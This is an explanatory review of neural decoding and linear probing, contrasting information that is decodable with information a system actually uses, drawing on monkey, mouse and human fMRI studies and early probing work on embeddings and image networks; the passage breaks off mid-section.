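# Neural Decoding, Linear Probes, and the Difference Between Decodable and Used Information

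## What decoding is, and how decodable information differs from used information

Neural decoding means predicting a variable, such as the picture a person is looking at or the choice an animal is about to make, from recordings of brain activity. Researchers collect recordings for which they know the variable's value, fit a statistical model to some of them, and test whether the model predicts the variable correctly on the rest. Machine-learning researchers do the same with artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind image classifiers and language models, and call it probing. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe broadly enough to cover both practices, as a model trained to relate a system's activations to features of interest that are defined independently of the system.

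A successful decoder shows that activity in a brain region or network layer is statistically related to the decoded variable. Researchers have often wanted to conclude that the brain or network also relies on that activity, but that conclusion needs separate evidence.

### Activity as a point in a space

Suppose a researcher records two neurons while an animal looks at a picture, and the first fires six times and the second four. The pair (6, 4) is a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. A third neuron adds a third axis. Nobody can draw the graph for a thousand neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the retina's output in the same way. About one million ganglion cells carry that output to the brain, so their average firing rates over a single glimpse form one point in a space of about a million dimensions.

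What each axis represents depends on the recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and each axis represents one voxel. Voxels are coarse, and a typical one in the primary visual cortex contains around 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016). In an artificial network, each axis represents one unit of a layer, and the researcher can read every unit without measurement noise.

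### The linear decoder and how researchers test it

The most common decoder is linear. It multiplies each activity value by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a threshold. With weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5, the point (6, 4) gives 12 − 4 = 8, which is above the threshold, so the decoder outputs "cat". The point (3, 3) gives 3, so it outputs "dog". The points where the sum equals the threshold form a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. This boundary divides the space in two, with one label on each side. For more than two labels, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector of a layer's activations, each row of W holds the weights for one label, and b holds one constant per label. The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.

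The weights come from training data, which are trials the researcher has labelled correctly. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the decoder labels these trials as accurately as it can. A voxel can receive a substantial weight without carrying any information about the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe two voxels with correlated noise, only one of which also carries a signal about the stimulus. Training gives the noise-only voxel a substantial negative weight because subtracting its activity cancels noise in the other voxel.

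A decoder's accuracy on its training data proves little. With 1,000 voxels and 100 trials, a linear decoder can almost always separate the training trials perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by coin toss, because it has more weights to adjust than trials to fit. To detect this overfitting, researchers hold some trials back and score the decoder only on those. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which each portion of the data serves once as the test set and the researcher averages the scores.

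The average then has to beat chance, the score of a decoder with no information. For two equally common labels, chance is 50%, but if 80% of the trials show cats, a decoder that always outputs "cat" scores 80%. A decoder can also beat chance by luck. On 100 test trials, guessing at random between two equally common labels gives 55 or more correct answers about 18% of the time, and 60 or more about 3% of the time.

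The meaning of a good decoding score also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. If an experiment uses one picture of a cat and one of a dog, Kriegeskorte and Douglas would expect a decoder to work on new recordings of responses to those pictures from any visual area, including the retina, because two different pictures evoke different patterns in all of them. Decoding responses to pictures of other cats and dogs is much harder, and only that test bears on whether the activity separates the two categories.

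### Why an unlimited decoder could find objects in the retina

Information theory measures how closely two variables are related by their mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows Y. Suppose that three variables form a chain X → Y → Z, meaning that Z depends on X only by way of Y. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

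This is the data-processing inequality. Processing Y can preserve information about X or lose it, and cannot add any.

The inferior temporal cortex is a late stage of the visual pathway, where many neurons respond selectively to faces and other complex shapes. When an animal glimpses an object, everything the cortex receives about it comes through the retina. So if a decoder can tell from the cortex's activity whether the animal sees a car, the retina's activity holds at least as much information about cars. A decoder free to compute any function could extract that information, for example by copying all the processing between retina and cortex and then applying the decoder that worked on the cortex. Its success would not mean that the retina itself recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

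The retina represents faces in a format that is hard to decode. As a face turns, comes closer or moves into shadow, the point that represents it moves through the space and traces out a curved surface. DiCarlo and Cox compare the surfaces of two faces to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets do not cross, so the information that distinguishes the faces is there, but no flat cut separates them. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) proposes that the visual pathway gradually flattens and separates these surfaces until a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to tell the faces apart. Some other variables are already easy to read in the retina. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* reports that a linear decoder could follow the position of a moving bar from retinal activity.

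*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied the same inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences yield the same vectors, BERT's output holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Researchers with a perfect probe would then learn only about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues proposed studying how easy the information is to extract instead, but left others to define ease of extraction.

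Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that brain areas do not generally form the chain that this reasoning assumes, since connections skip stages and run backwards. Information can reach a late area without passing through the intermediate area that a researcher has recorded.

### Present, extractable and used

Information about a variable is present in some activity when the mutual information between them is greater than zero. Whether it is extractable depends on a choice of decoder, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this an exact form. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define

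I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average prediction loss that a predictor in V can reach when it has X as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

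Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so decryption leaves the mutual information unchanged. For a reader with ordinary computing power, the usable information is close to zero before decryption and large afterwards. Processing can therefore create usable information even though it cannot create mutual information. This resolves a puzzle that Alain and Bengio raised about image classifiers. Deeper layers hold no more information about the label than earlier ones, yet linear probes predict the label better from the deeper layers.

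Linear decoders can also miss a variable entirely. If a unit's activity a varies symmetrically around zero and the variable of interest is a², a linear prediction from a explains none of the variance in a², even though squaring a gives it exactly. Neuroscientists still favour linear decoders because a neuron roughly sums weighted inputs and fires above a threshold, so a single downstream neuron with suitable connections could decode whatever a linear decoder can. Ivanova and colleagues caution that the branches that receive a neuron's inputs often compute nonlinearly, as do most of the steps between layers in artificial networks for language.

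Pimentel and colleagues show that the performance of any particular probe gives a lower bound on the information present. A weak probe may extract much less than the model can. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use, but this is right only if the probe is at least as powerful as the model's own later layers.

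Information is used when it affects the system that receives it. In an example from de-Wit and colleagues, a wire connects a thermostat's temperature gauge to a heater. The current in the wire counts as information because the heater switches on or off in response to it. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, an engineer with a meter might still read the temperature from the strength of the current, but that strength would not affect the heater. In their terms, most brain imaging treats the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when the question of interest is what the rest of the cortex receives.

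Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a formal causal definition of use. A classifier uses a variable M if setting M to one value instead of another changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. This definition applies to the classifier as a whole. Testing whether the classifier uses the copy of M in a particular layer requires intervening on that layer.

### A toy system

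Suppose a system's input has two features, s and z. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and z equals s on 90% of trials. The system's output is a weighted sum of the values in a single layer. To find out whether the system uses z, a researcher trains a linear probe to predict z from that layer. Chance accuracy is 50%.

In case A, the layer stores only s, and the output is s. The most accurate probe for z outputs s as its guess, which is correct on 90% of held-out trials. By the definition above, the layer contains information about z (0.53 bits of a possible 1), but only through s. Among trials with the same s, the activity is identical whatever z is.

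In case B the layer stores both values, (s, z), and the output weights are (1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) scores 100%. If the researcher erases z by setting the second value to zero, the output is still s on every trial.

Case C uses the same layer, but its output weights are (1, 0.5). The probe again scores 100%, and this time erasing z changes the output.

| Case | Layer stores | Output weights | Probe accuracy for z | Output when s = 1, z = −1 | Output after erasing z |
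|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 (no separate z to erase) |
| B | s and z | 1, 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| C | s and z | 1, 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

Cases B and C differ only in the weights after the layer, so the layer's activity is identical in both on every trial. No decoder could use that activity to tell the two cases apart, however much data it had.

The gap between 90% and 100% doesn't reliably distinguish case A from case B, because a little noise can remove it. Suppose that in case B the recording of the second value has the wrong sign on a random 10% of trials. The probe then has two clues to z, the recorded value and s, and each is right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of trials. They disagree on 18%, where the probe can do no better than chance, which adds 9 percentage points. The best possible accuracy is therefore 90%, the same as in case A.

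Su and Zhang prove that decodability does not imply use with an example of the same form as case B, in which a layer holds two independent variables and the output depends on only one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. Something similar happens in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

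Information that accounts for little of the variation in a layer's activity may still be used. If the layer in case C stored 0.01z and the output weight on it were 50, z would make up almost none of the layer's variance, but the output would be unchanged. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that in the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could decode phonetic features that accounted for a negligible fraction of the variation in activity. That small share does not rule out that the model uses those features.

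### Evidence that could separate the cases

A researcher can distinguish case A from case B by testing the probe on inputs in which s and z vary independently. Accuracy then drops to 50% if the layer stores only s, and stays at 100% if the layer also stores z. Control tasks, in which a probe is trained on arbitrary labels, address the separate concern that the probe itself has memorised the answers.

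Telling case B from case C requires looking at the output. If the output differs between trials that have the same s but different z, then z reaches the output, though possibly by a route that bypasses the recorded layer. Comparisons between decoding and behaviour provide this kind of evidence. A more direct test is to change the activity itself and see whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers can suppress the activity, by inactivation in a brain or ablation in an artificial network, or replace it with activity that encodes a different value of z.

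Interventions can also mislead. In case A, deleting the direction the probe reads deletes s, so the output changes and a researcher might wrongly attribute the change to z. In case C, suppose the researcher sees only the sign of the output, as with an animal that presses one of two levers. Erasing z never changes the sign, because s always outweighs z, even though z contributes to the output on every trial.

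## Decoding studies of brains, from single neurons to brain scans

The toy system stored each value in its own place. In the motor cortex, a region that helps control movement, most neurons change their firing for reaches in every direction, so no single neuron shows where the arm is about to go. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University decoded the direction from many of these neurons together, using a method called the population vector.

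### The direction of a reach

In the first experiments, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes, a monkey moved a handle from the centre of a circle to one of eight lights around it. About 75% of the motor-cortex cells active during these movements fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for directions further from it. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, extended the work to three dimensions. A rhesus monkey held down a central button and then reached for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. Of 282 neurons, 224 followed this rule closely enough to count as tuned:

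d(M) = b + k cos θ

Here d(M) is the neuron's firing rate during a movement in direction M, b is its baseline, θ is the angle between M and its preferred direction, and k is the largest rise above the baseline. The tuning is broad because the cosine falls slowly. A movement 60° away from the preferred direction still produces half the maximum rise.

To combine the neurons, the researchers gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the change in the neuron's firing from baseline, and a neuron that fired below baseline had its arrow reversed. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

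P(M) = Σᵢ (dᵢ(M) − bᵢ) Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is an arrow of length one in neuron i's preferred direction.

Suppose four neurons have preferred directions of 0° (right), 90° (up), 180° (left) and 270° (down), each with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a k of 10. The arm moves in the 30° direction.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
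| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

The contributions add up to (17.3, 10), a vector pointing at 30°, although no neuron prefers that direction. If noise lowers the first neuron's rate by four spikes per second, the vector shifts to 37°. In a large population, such errors tend to cancel. The population vector missed the true direction by 15.8° on average with all 224 neurons, and by 29.7° with 12 neurons drawn at random from them.

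The 15.8° comes from the same eight movements the researchers used to estimate the preferred directions, so it is not a held-out score. They also reported a preliminary experiment with 88 neurons, in which the vector predicted eight new directions well from four new starting points. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, then used 475 neurons from two monkeys and found an average error of 14.6°. They also recalculated the vector every 20 milliseconds. In the example they show, it pointed in the direction of the reach 160 milliseconds before the arm moved.

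The population vector is a linear decoder whose weights come from the neurons' preferred directions, not from training that minimises errors. Its accuracy therefore depends on how those directions are spread. For example, two neurons that prefer 0° and 45° would give a vector at 18° for a movement at 0°. The 1988 study proved that the vector matches the movement direction exactly if, among other conditions, the preferred directions cover space evenly.

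A signal that precedes a movement and matches its direction could help cause the movement, but the match does not establish that the motor cortex works by representing direction. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) argues for a different account, in which the neural population's activity at each moment drives its activity at the next. Direction could be decoded from the activity under either account.

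### Brain–machine interfaces

The dispute doesn't matter for some purposes, such as building a brain–machine interface, which turns recorded activity into commands for a computer cursor or a prosthetic limb. Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002), in *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, calculated a population vector from about 18 cells in monkeys' motor and premotor cortex while the animals reached for targets in a three-dimensional virtual environment. They compared an open-loop arrangement, in which they reconstructed the movement from the recordings afterwards, with a closed-loop one, in which the animal saw the decoded movement as it happened and could correct the cursor's errors.

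The designer of such a device needs a decoder that predicts the intended movement. The decoder may rely on activity that merely accompanies the intention, and may weight neurons in a way that no part of the brain does, as long as the cursor goes where the user wants. Its success shows that the machine can use the information in the activity, but doesn't show whether the brain does. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the field therefore pays little attention to whether its decoders are biologically plausible and draws no conclusions about neural function from their success. They argue that decoding in cognitive neuroscience typically gives no better grounds for such conclusions.

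### Object identity in the monkey's temporal cortex

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, decoded what an animal sees rather than its movements. Two monkeys looked at 77 grey-scale pictures while the researchers recorded spikes at more than 300 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the late visual area described above. The pictures fell into eight categories, including human faces, monkey faces, vehicles and foods. For each site, the decoder's input was the number of spikes in each of the four 50-millisecond intervals between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. With 256 sites, this gives 1,024 numbers per presentation. The researchers trained one linear classifier for each category, and the decoder's answer was the category whose classifier gave the largest output.

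With 256 sites, the decoder identified the correct category on 94% of held-out presentations, where chance was 12.5%. A second decoder, trained to identify individual objects, was correct on 72%, where chance was 1.3%. With 100 sites, the scores were 81% and 49%. A single 12.5-millisecond interval, in which a site fired only 0.18 spikes on average, was enough for 70% accuracy on category.

Two further tests show that the decoder did more than recognise 77 arbitrary patterns. It performed substantially worse when the researchers sorted the objects into random groups instead of meaningful categories. A decoder trained on objects at one size and position lost less than 10% of its performance when tested on the same objects at other sizes and positions. Hung and colleagues report that a decoder trained on activity in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of the pathway, would not generalise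 to new positions.

This fits the account that DiCarlo and Cox published two years later, in which the visual pathway gradually makes objects linearly separable. They call the process untangling, and a small example shows what it involves. Suppose two early visual neurons respond to objects A and B as follows, with firing rates measured relative to each neuron's average:

| | Object on the left | Object on the right |
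|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A decoder trained only on the left can rely on the second neuron, which is positive for A and negative for B there, but the same rule is always wrong on the right. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two values can separate A from B at all four points. The product of the two values is 1 for A and −1 for B in both positions, so if a later neuron computes that product, a threshold on its activity separates the objects.

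To test whether later stages separate objects better, researchers have to compare stages with the same decoder. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* did this in rats, with equal samples of 6 to 96 neurons from each of four visual areas. In one test, a linear classifier had to separate two objects with a single boundary across changes in their appearance. In the other, a boundary learned from one view of each object had to work on different views. The researchers used only pairs of objects with similar luminance, because a classifier could otherwise have told the objects apart by brightness.

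### The case for linear decoders

Hung and colleagues argued that a single downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum as each of their classifiers. They suggested the prefrontal cortex as one place where this might happen, with different connection strengths for different tasks. Ritchie and colleagues report that some researchers went further and defined a variable as explicitly represented if a linear decoder can read it.

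Researchers also preferred linear decoders out of caution. Frank Tong and Yukiyasu Kamitani warned that a nonlinear decoder might succeed because of tuning produced by the analysis rather than tuning in the brain. Hung and colleagues lost little accuracy by using a linear decoder, since more complex classifiers did no better with more than 64 recording sites.

A neuron could compute the sum, but this doesn't establish that any neuron has the connections to do so. Hung and colleagues drew their sites at random from recordings made one after another in two monkeys, so no actual neuron received the pattern that their decoder read. They cautioned that the brain might not use the same coding scheme or rely only on the inferior temporal cortex. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, so the experiment included no behaviour that the object information could have guided.

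### Patterns in human brain scans

Researchers using fMRI traditionally averaged the signal over all the voxels in a region and tested whether the average differed between conditions. Averaging reduces noise, but it also discards any information in the pattern across voxels. Suppose a region has two voxels, which respond to faces with (7, 3) and to cats with (3, 7). The average is 5 in both cases, but a decoder that subtracts the second value from the first gets 4 for faces and −4 for cats. Methods that use the pattern across voxels are called multivariate pattern analysis, or MVPA.

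Researchers comparing average responses had identified the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces, and many took it to be a specialised module for processing them. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) looked at patterns of activity in a wider stretch of the same cortex in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. According to NeuroVault's *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, they scanned six people who viewed faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures.

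Haxby and colleagues' decoder used no trained weights. They divided each person's data in half and correlated the patterns in one half with those in the other. If the pattern for faces in the first half resembled the pattern for faces in the second half more than it resembled the pattern for cats, the decoder had correctly distinguished faces from cats. They could still identify the category a person was viewing after they excluded the regions that responded most strongly to it, so information about faces was available outside the regions that responded most to faces. The regions that responded most to one category also had distinct patterns for all the others.

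Haxby and colleagues concluded that representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap. The scans alone could not show whether people use the patterns outside the face area to recognise a face.

Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) cite this study and a 2003 study by David Cox and Robert Savoy as early demonstrations that a statistical decoder can learn to predict the category of a viewed object from fMRI patterns. The two methods, comparing correlations and training a classifier, became the basic forms of MVPA.

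Kamitani and Tong (2005) used a linear decoder on fMRI data to identify the orientation of the edges a person was viewing. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and neurons that respond to the same angle sit together in columns narrower than a voxel. Each voxel contains neurons tuned to many angles, so researchers had expected it to respond about equally to every orientation. Kamitani and Tong predicted that voxels would still have slight biases, and that a decoder could combine these into a reliable signal.

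Pooling many voxels can make a decoder much more accurate. Suppose a voxel's average responses to two orientations differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A decoder using that voxel alone would be right 54% of the time. With 100 such voxels and independent noise, the difference grows to two standard deviations, and the best linear decoder is right 84% of the time. If half the voxels favour one orientation and half the other, the region's average response is the same for both, so averaging would not distinguish them.

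Linear decoders recovered the orientation that people were viewing from activity in early visual areas. A decoder trained on unambiguous images also predicted what people subjectively perceived when they viewed an ambiguous one. Researchers still dispute the source of the voxels' orientation biases. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, favour an orientation map much coarser than the columns.

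The case for linear decoders is weaker with fMRI. A downstream neuron receives spikes from particular cells, not the blood-oxygen signal of a voxel, so a linear decoder that succeeds on voxels does not imitate a readout that any neuron could perform.

### A map of the mouse brain

Most of these studies examined one region, or a few that the researchers had chosen in advance. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, instead recorded across the brain while mice performed a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted Neuropixels probes, thin shafts with many recording sites, 699 times and reached 279 brain areas. Their sorting software found 621,733 units, some of them mixtures of several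 neurons. Of these, 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated single neuron, and the main analyses covered 201 regions with enough such neurons.

On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a delay for an error. The researchers varied the contrast of the patch, making it invisible on some trials. They also showed it on one side 80% of the time for blocks of trials, so a mouse could do better than chance by remembering which side had been more common.

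For each region and each variable, the researchers fitted a linear or logistic regression to the neurons' spike counts.

| Variable | Period decoded | Where decoding succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | Visual cortex and visual thalamus, and parts of the frontal cortex, midbrain and hindbrain |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | More regions than for the patch, with the strongest results mostly below the cortex |
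| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Nearly all regions, and almost perfectly in many |
| Wheel speed | From 200 ms before the wheel moved to 1 second after | 163 of the 201 regions |

Beating 50% would have been too weak a test for these decoders, because a probe can shift slowly in the tissue during a session, and the resulting drift in the recording can line up by accident with the blocks of trials. Meshulam and colleagues therefore generated artificial sequences of trials under the same rules as the real ones. The mouse had never seen these sequences, so any success in decoding them had to come from drift or chance, and the score on the real sequence had to be higher than the scores on the artificial ones. For wheel movements, they used movements from other sessions as the comparison.

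This control does not separate variables that are correlated within the task. The mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials, so a decoder could identify the side of the patch about 81% of the time from a region that carried only the mouse's choice, just as a probe of the layer in case A of the toy system could guess z from s. The researchers therefore also compared trials that differed in one variable while the others stayed the same. In this comparison, 4% of neurons responded to choice and only 0.5% to the side of the patch. The neurons that responded to the side were in fewer regions than the decoders had suggested, though some of those regions were still outside the classical visual system.

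The finding that reward can be decoded from nearly every region has a similar problem. Mice lick when water arrives, and much of the neural activity after a reward rose and fell with the licking, about ten times a second. In many regions, decoders that appeared to detect success may have been detecting the tongue's movements.

Newer probes record from many brain regions at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels simultaneously in mice that had learned sequences of directed licks. They decoded the details of the movements from more than 20 regions.

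The recordings cannot rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour, although Meshulam and colleagues argue that their results do. The choice signals came before the wheel moved, so they cannot be sensations produced by the movement. But the researchers allow that some may be corollary discharge, a copy of a motor command that the brain sends to other regions. A decoder could read the animal's choice from a region that received such a copy, even if that region had no part in making the choice or carrying it out. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot determine what each system contributes, and they cite earlier work in which silencing regions with decision-related activity sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

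Haxby and colleagues found face information outside the face area, which was informative because many researchers had expected to find it only inside that area. In the mouse, a decoder can read wheel speed from 81% of the regions tested, so finding the signal in one more region does little to help researchers work out which regions control the wheel.

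## Probing studies of artificial networks, and what they owe to neuroscience

Machine-learning researchers began publishing probing studies in 2015, ten years after Hung and colleagues decoded objects from the monkey's temporal cortex. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names two papers from 2015 as perhaps the first, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Both examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. An algorithm computes the vectors from a large body of text, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors.

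### Words and sentences as vectors

Researchers often tested embeddings by checking whether they improved a larger system, such as a parser, which revealed little about what the vectors contained. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, instead trained a linear classifier to predict grammatical labels from the vector of a single word, for six kinds of embedding and seven languages. Five of the labels were the word's part of speech, gender, case, number and tense. The other two, which depend on the sentence, were the part of speech of the word it attaches to grammatically and the type of attachment.

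Köhn needed an upper limit for the scores as well as a lower one. "Put" can be past or present but has only one vector, so no classifier could label its tense correctly every time. Köhn estimated the limit by giving every word its most frequent label, and the better embeddings scored close to it.

A high score also shows something about how the vectors are arranged. Köhn's classifier computes one weighted sum for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. If it labels two points "noun", the noun sum is the largest at both. Every sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line between them, so the noun sum is the largest all the way along. Each label therefore occupies a single region without holes or dents. An earlier study had sorted one kind of embedding into 1,000 clusters and given each cluster a part of speech, which was right for at most 85.8% of words. Köhn's linear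 classifier reached 94.4%.

An embedding is only a table of vectors, with no later stage that could use them, so the question of use arises once researchers probe a working network. Belinkov reports that Shi, Padhi and Knight did so in 2016 with a recurrent network for translation, which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its activations after each word. Unlike older translation systems, this one had no grammar built in. To find out how much it had learned, they trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from its activations.

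Other groups probed vectors that represent whole sentences. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed pairs such as "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor", which contain the same words but differ in who does what. In a first experiment, they used logistic regression to classify whether "school" was acting or being acted upon. Accuracy was 48% and 49% for two methods that average the vectors of a sentence's words, where chance was 50%, and 91% for skip-thought, a recurrent network that reads the words in order. Whether "school" was in the sentence could be decoded perfectly from all three kinds of vector. Ettinger and colleagues cautioned that word order alone might have been enough to produce the skip-thought result, because their test sentences were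 so simple.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used a small nonlinear network to predict three basic properties of a sentence from its vector: how many words it has, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. They compared averaged word vectors with vectors from a recurrent network that compresses each sentence into a single vector, from which a second network reconstructs the sentence.

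A classifier did surprisingly well with the averaged vectors, sorting sentences into eight ranges of length with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy fell only slightly. They traced the effect to the norm of the vector, its distance from zero. If word vectors vary independently around zero, they partly cancel when averaged, and the norm shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n words. The vector of a 20-word sentence would have about half the norm of the vector of a 5-word one, so averaging itself makes sentence length decodable.

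Using averaged word vectors, the classifier was also 70% accurate at identifying which of two words came first in a sentence, even though averaging discards word order. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the classifier only the vectors of the two words, accuracy dropped by about three points. The classifier had mostly learned which words tend to come first in English. With the recurrent network's sentence vectors, it reached 91%, and removing those vectors lowered accuracy much more.

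Probe accuracy did not always follow the system's performance. When Adi and colleagues enlarged the recurrent network's vectors from 750 numbers to 1,000, their classifier became worse at detecting which words a sentence contained, but the reconstructed sentences did not show the same decline. They suggested that the network that reconstructed the sentences had become good enough at predicting English to rely less on the vector.

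### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers. They fitted a separate softmax classifier, or probe, to each layer and trained it to predict the same labels as the network. During training, error signals normally travel backwards through a network's layers and change their weights. Alain and Bengio blocked these signals at each probe, so training a probe changed only its own weights. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

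Unlike a thermometer, a probe has to learn from labelled examples. A linear probe that uses 2,048 activation values to choose among 1,000 categories has about two million weights. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs could overfit and make the measurements meaningless, so they reduced the number of values each probe received. They also preferred linear probes to multi-layer ones because training a linear softmax probe cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

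The data-processing inequality motivated Alain and Bengio's study. Later layers of a network cannot add information about a photograph, so they must instead make the existing information easier to use. To illustrate the difference, Alain and Bengio printed a picture of a lion beside a page of raw computer code for it. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the picture. A network's last layer is itself a linear classifier, so training directly favours activations that a linear classifier can separate there. Training puts no such direct pressure on the earlier layers, and Alain and Bengio wanted to see how separable the categories were in each of them.

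Alain and Bengio's largest test used ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories through 16 successive blocks. Each block adds a correction to the activations it receives. The activations form a stack of grids, called channels, whose positions correspond to positions in the picture. The researchers averaged each channel into a single number before training the probes. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 0.999.

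| Position of the probe | Channels | Error on held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| After block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| After block 4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| After block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

Part of this fall in error may come from the measurement. Probes on later blocks had more inputs, and averaging discards more detail from the large grids of early blocks than from the small grids of late ones. But from block 8 to block 13, the number of channels and the grid size stayed the same, and the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51. The blocks do make the categories easier to separate linearly, as the visual pathway does in DiCarlo and Cox's account.

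The fall in error does not show that ResNet-50 uses what a probe reads, since the next block may transform the activations in a completely different way. Alain and Bengio suggested that researchers could also probe for properties other than the network's own labels, to find out whether a given layer contains information about them.

A linear probe on raw images of handwritten digits misclassified 8% of them. A probe after the layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network, whose weights were still random, misclassified only 2%. The largest improvement came at the first step that sets negative values to zero. Even with random weights, this step lets a linear probe draw boundaries that would be curved or bent in terms of the original pixel values. Accurate decoding from a layer therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has learned anything. Belinkov describes several later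 studies that trained probes on randomised networks to measure how well a probe could score without any learning by the network.

In another experiment, Alain and Bengio took a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network could then learn, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, even though their weights were not zero. The network's overall error would not have shown that half of it was idle.

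### Testing a hypothesis about an algorithm

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used probes to find out how a network calculates, extending work from their 2016 workshop paper, *Diagnostic Classifiers*. They trained a recurrent network with 15 units to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time, and output the answer. The network might work out the innermost brackets first and store unfinished results for later, or it might keep a running total and track whether to add or subtract each new number. The two methods require different intermediate values.

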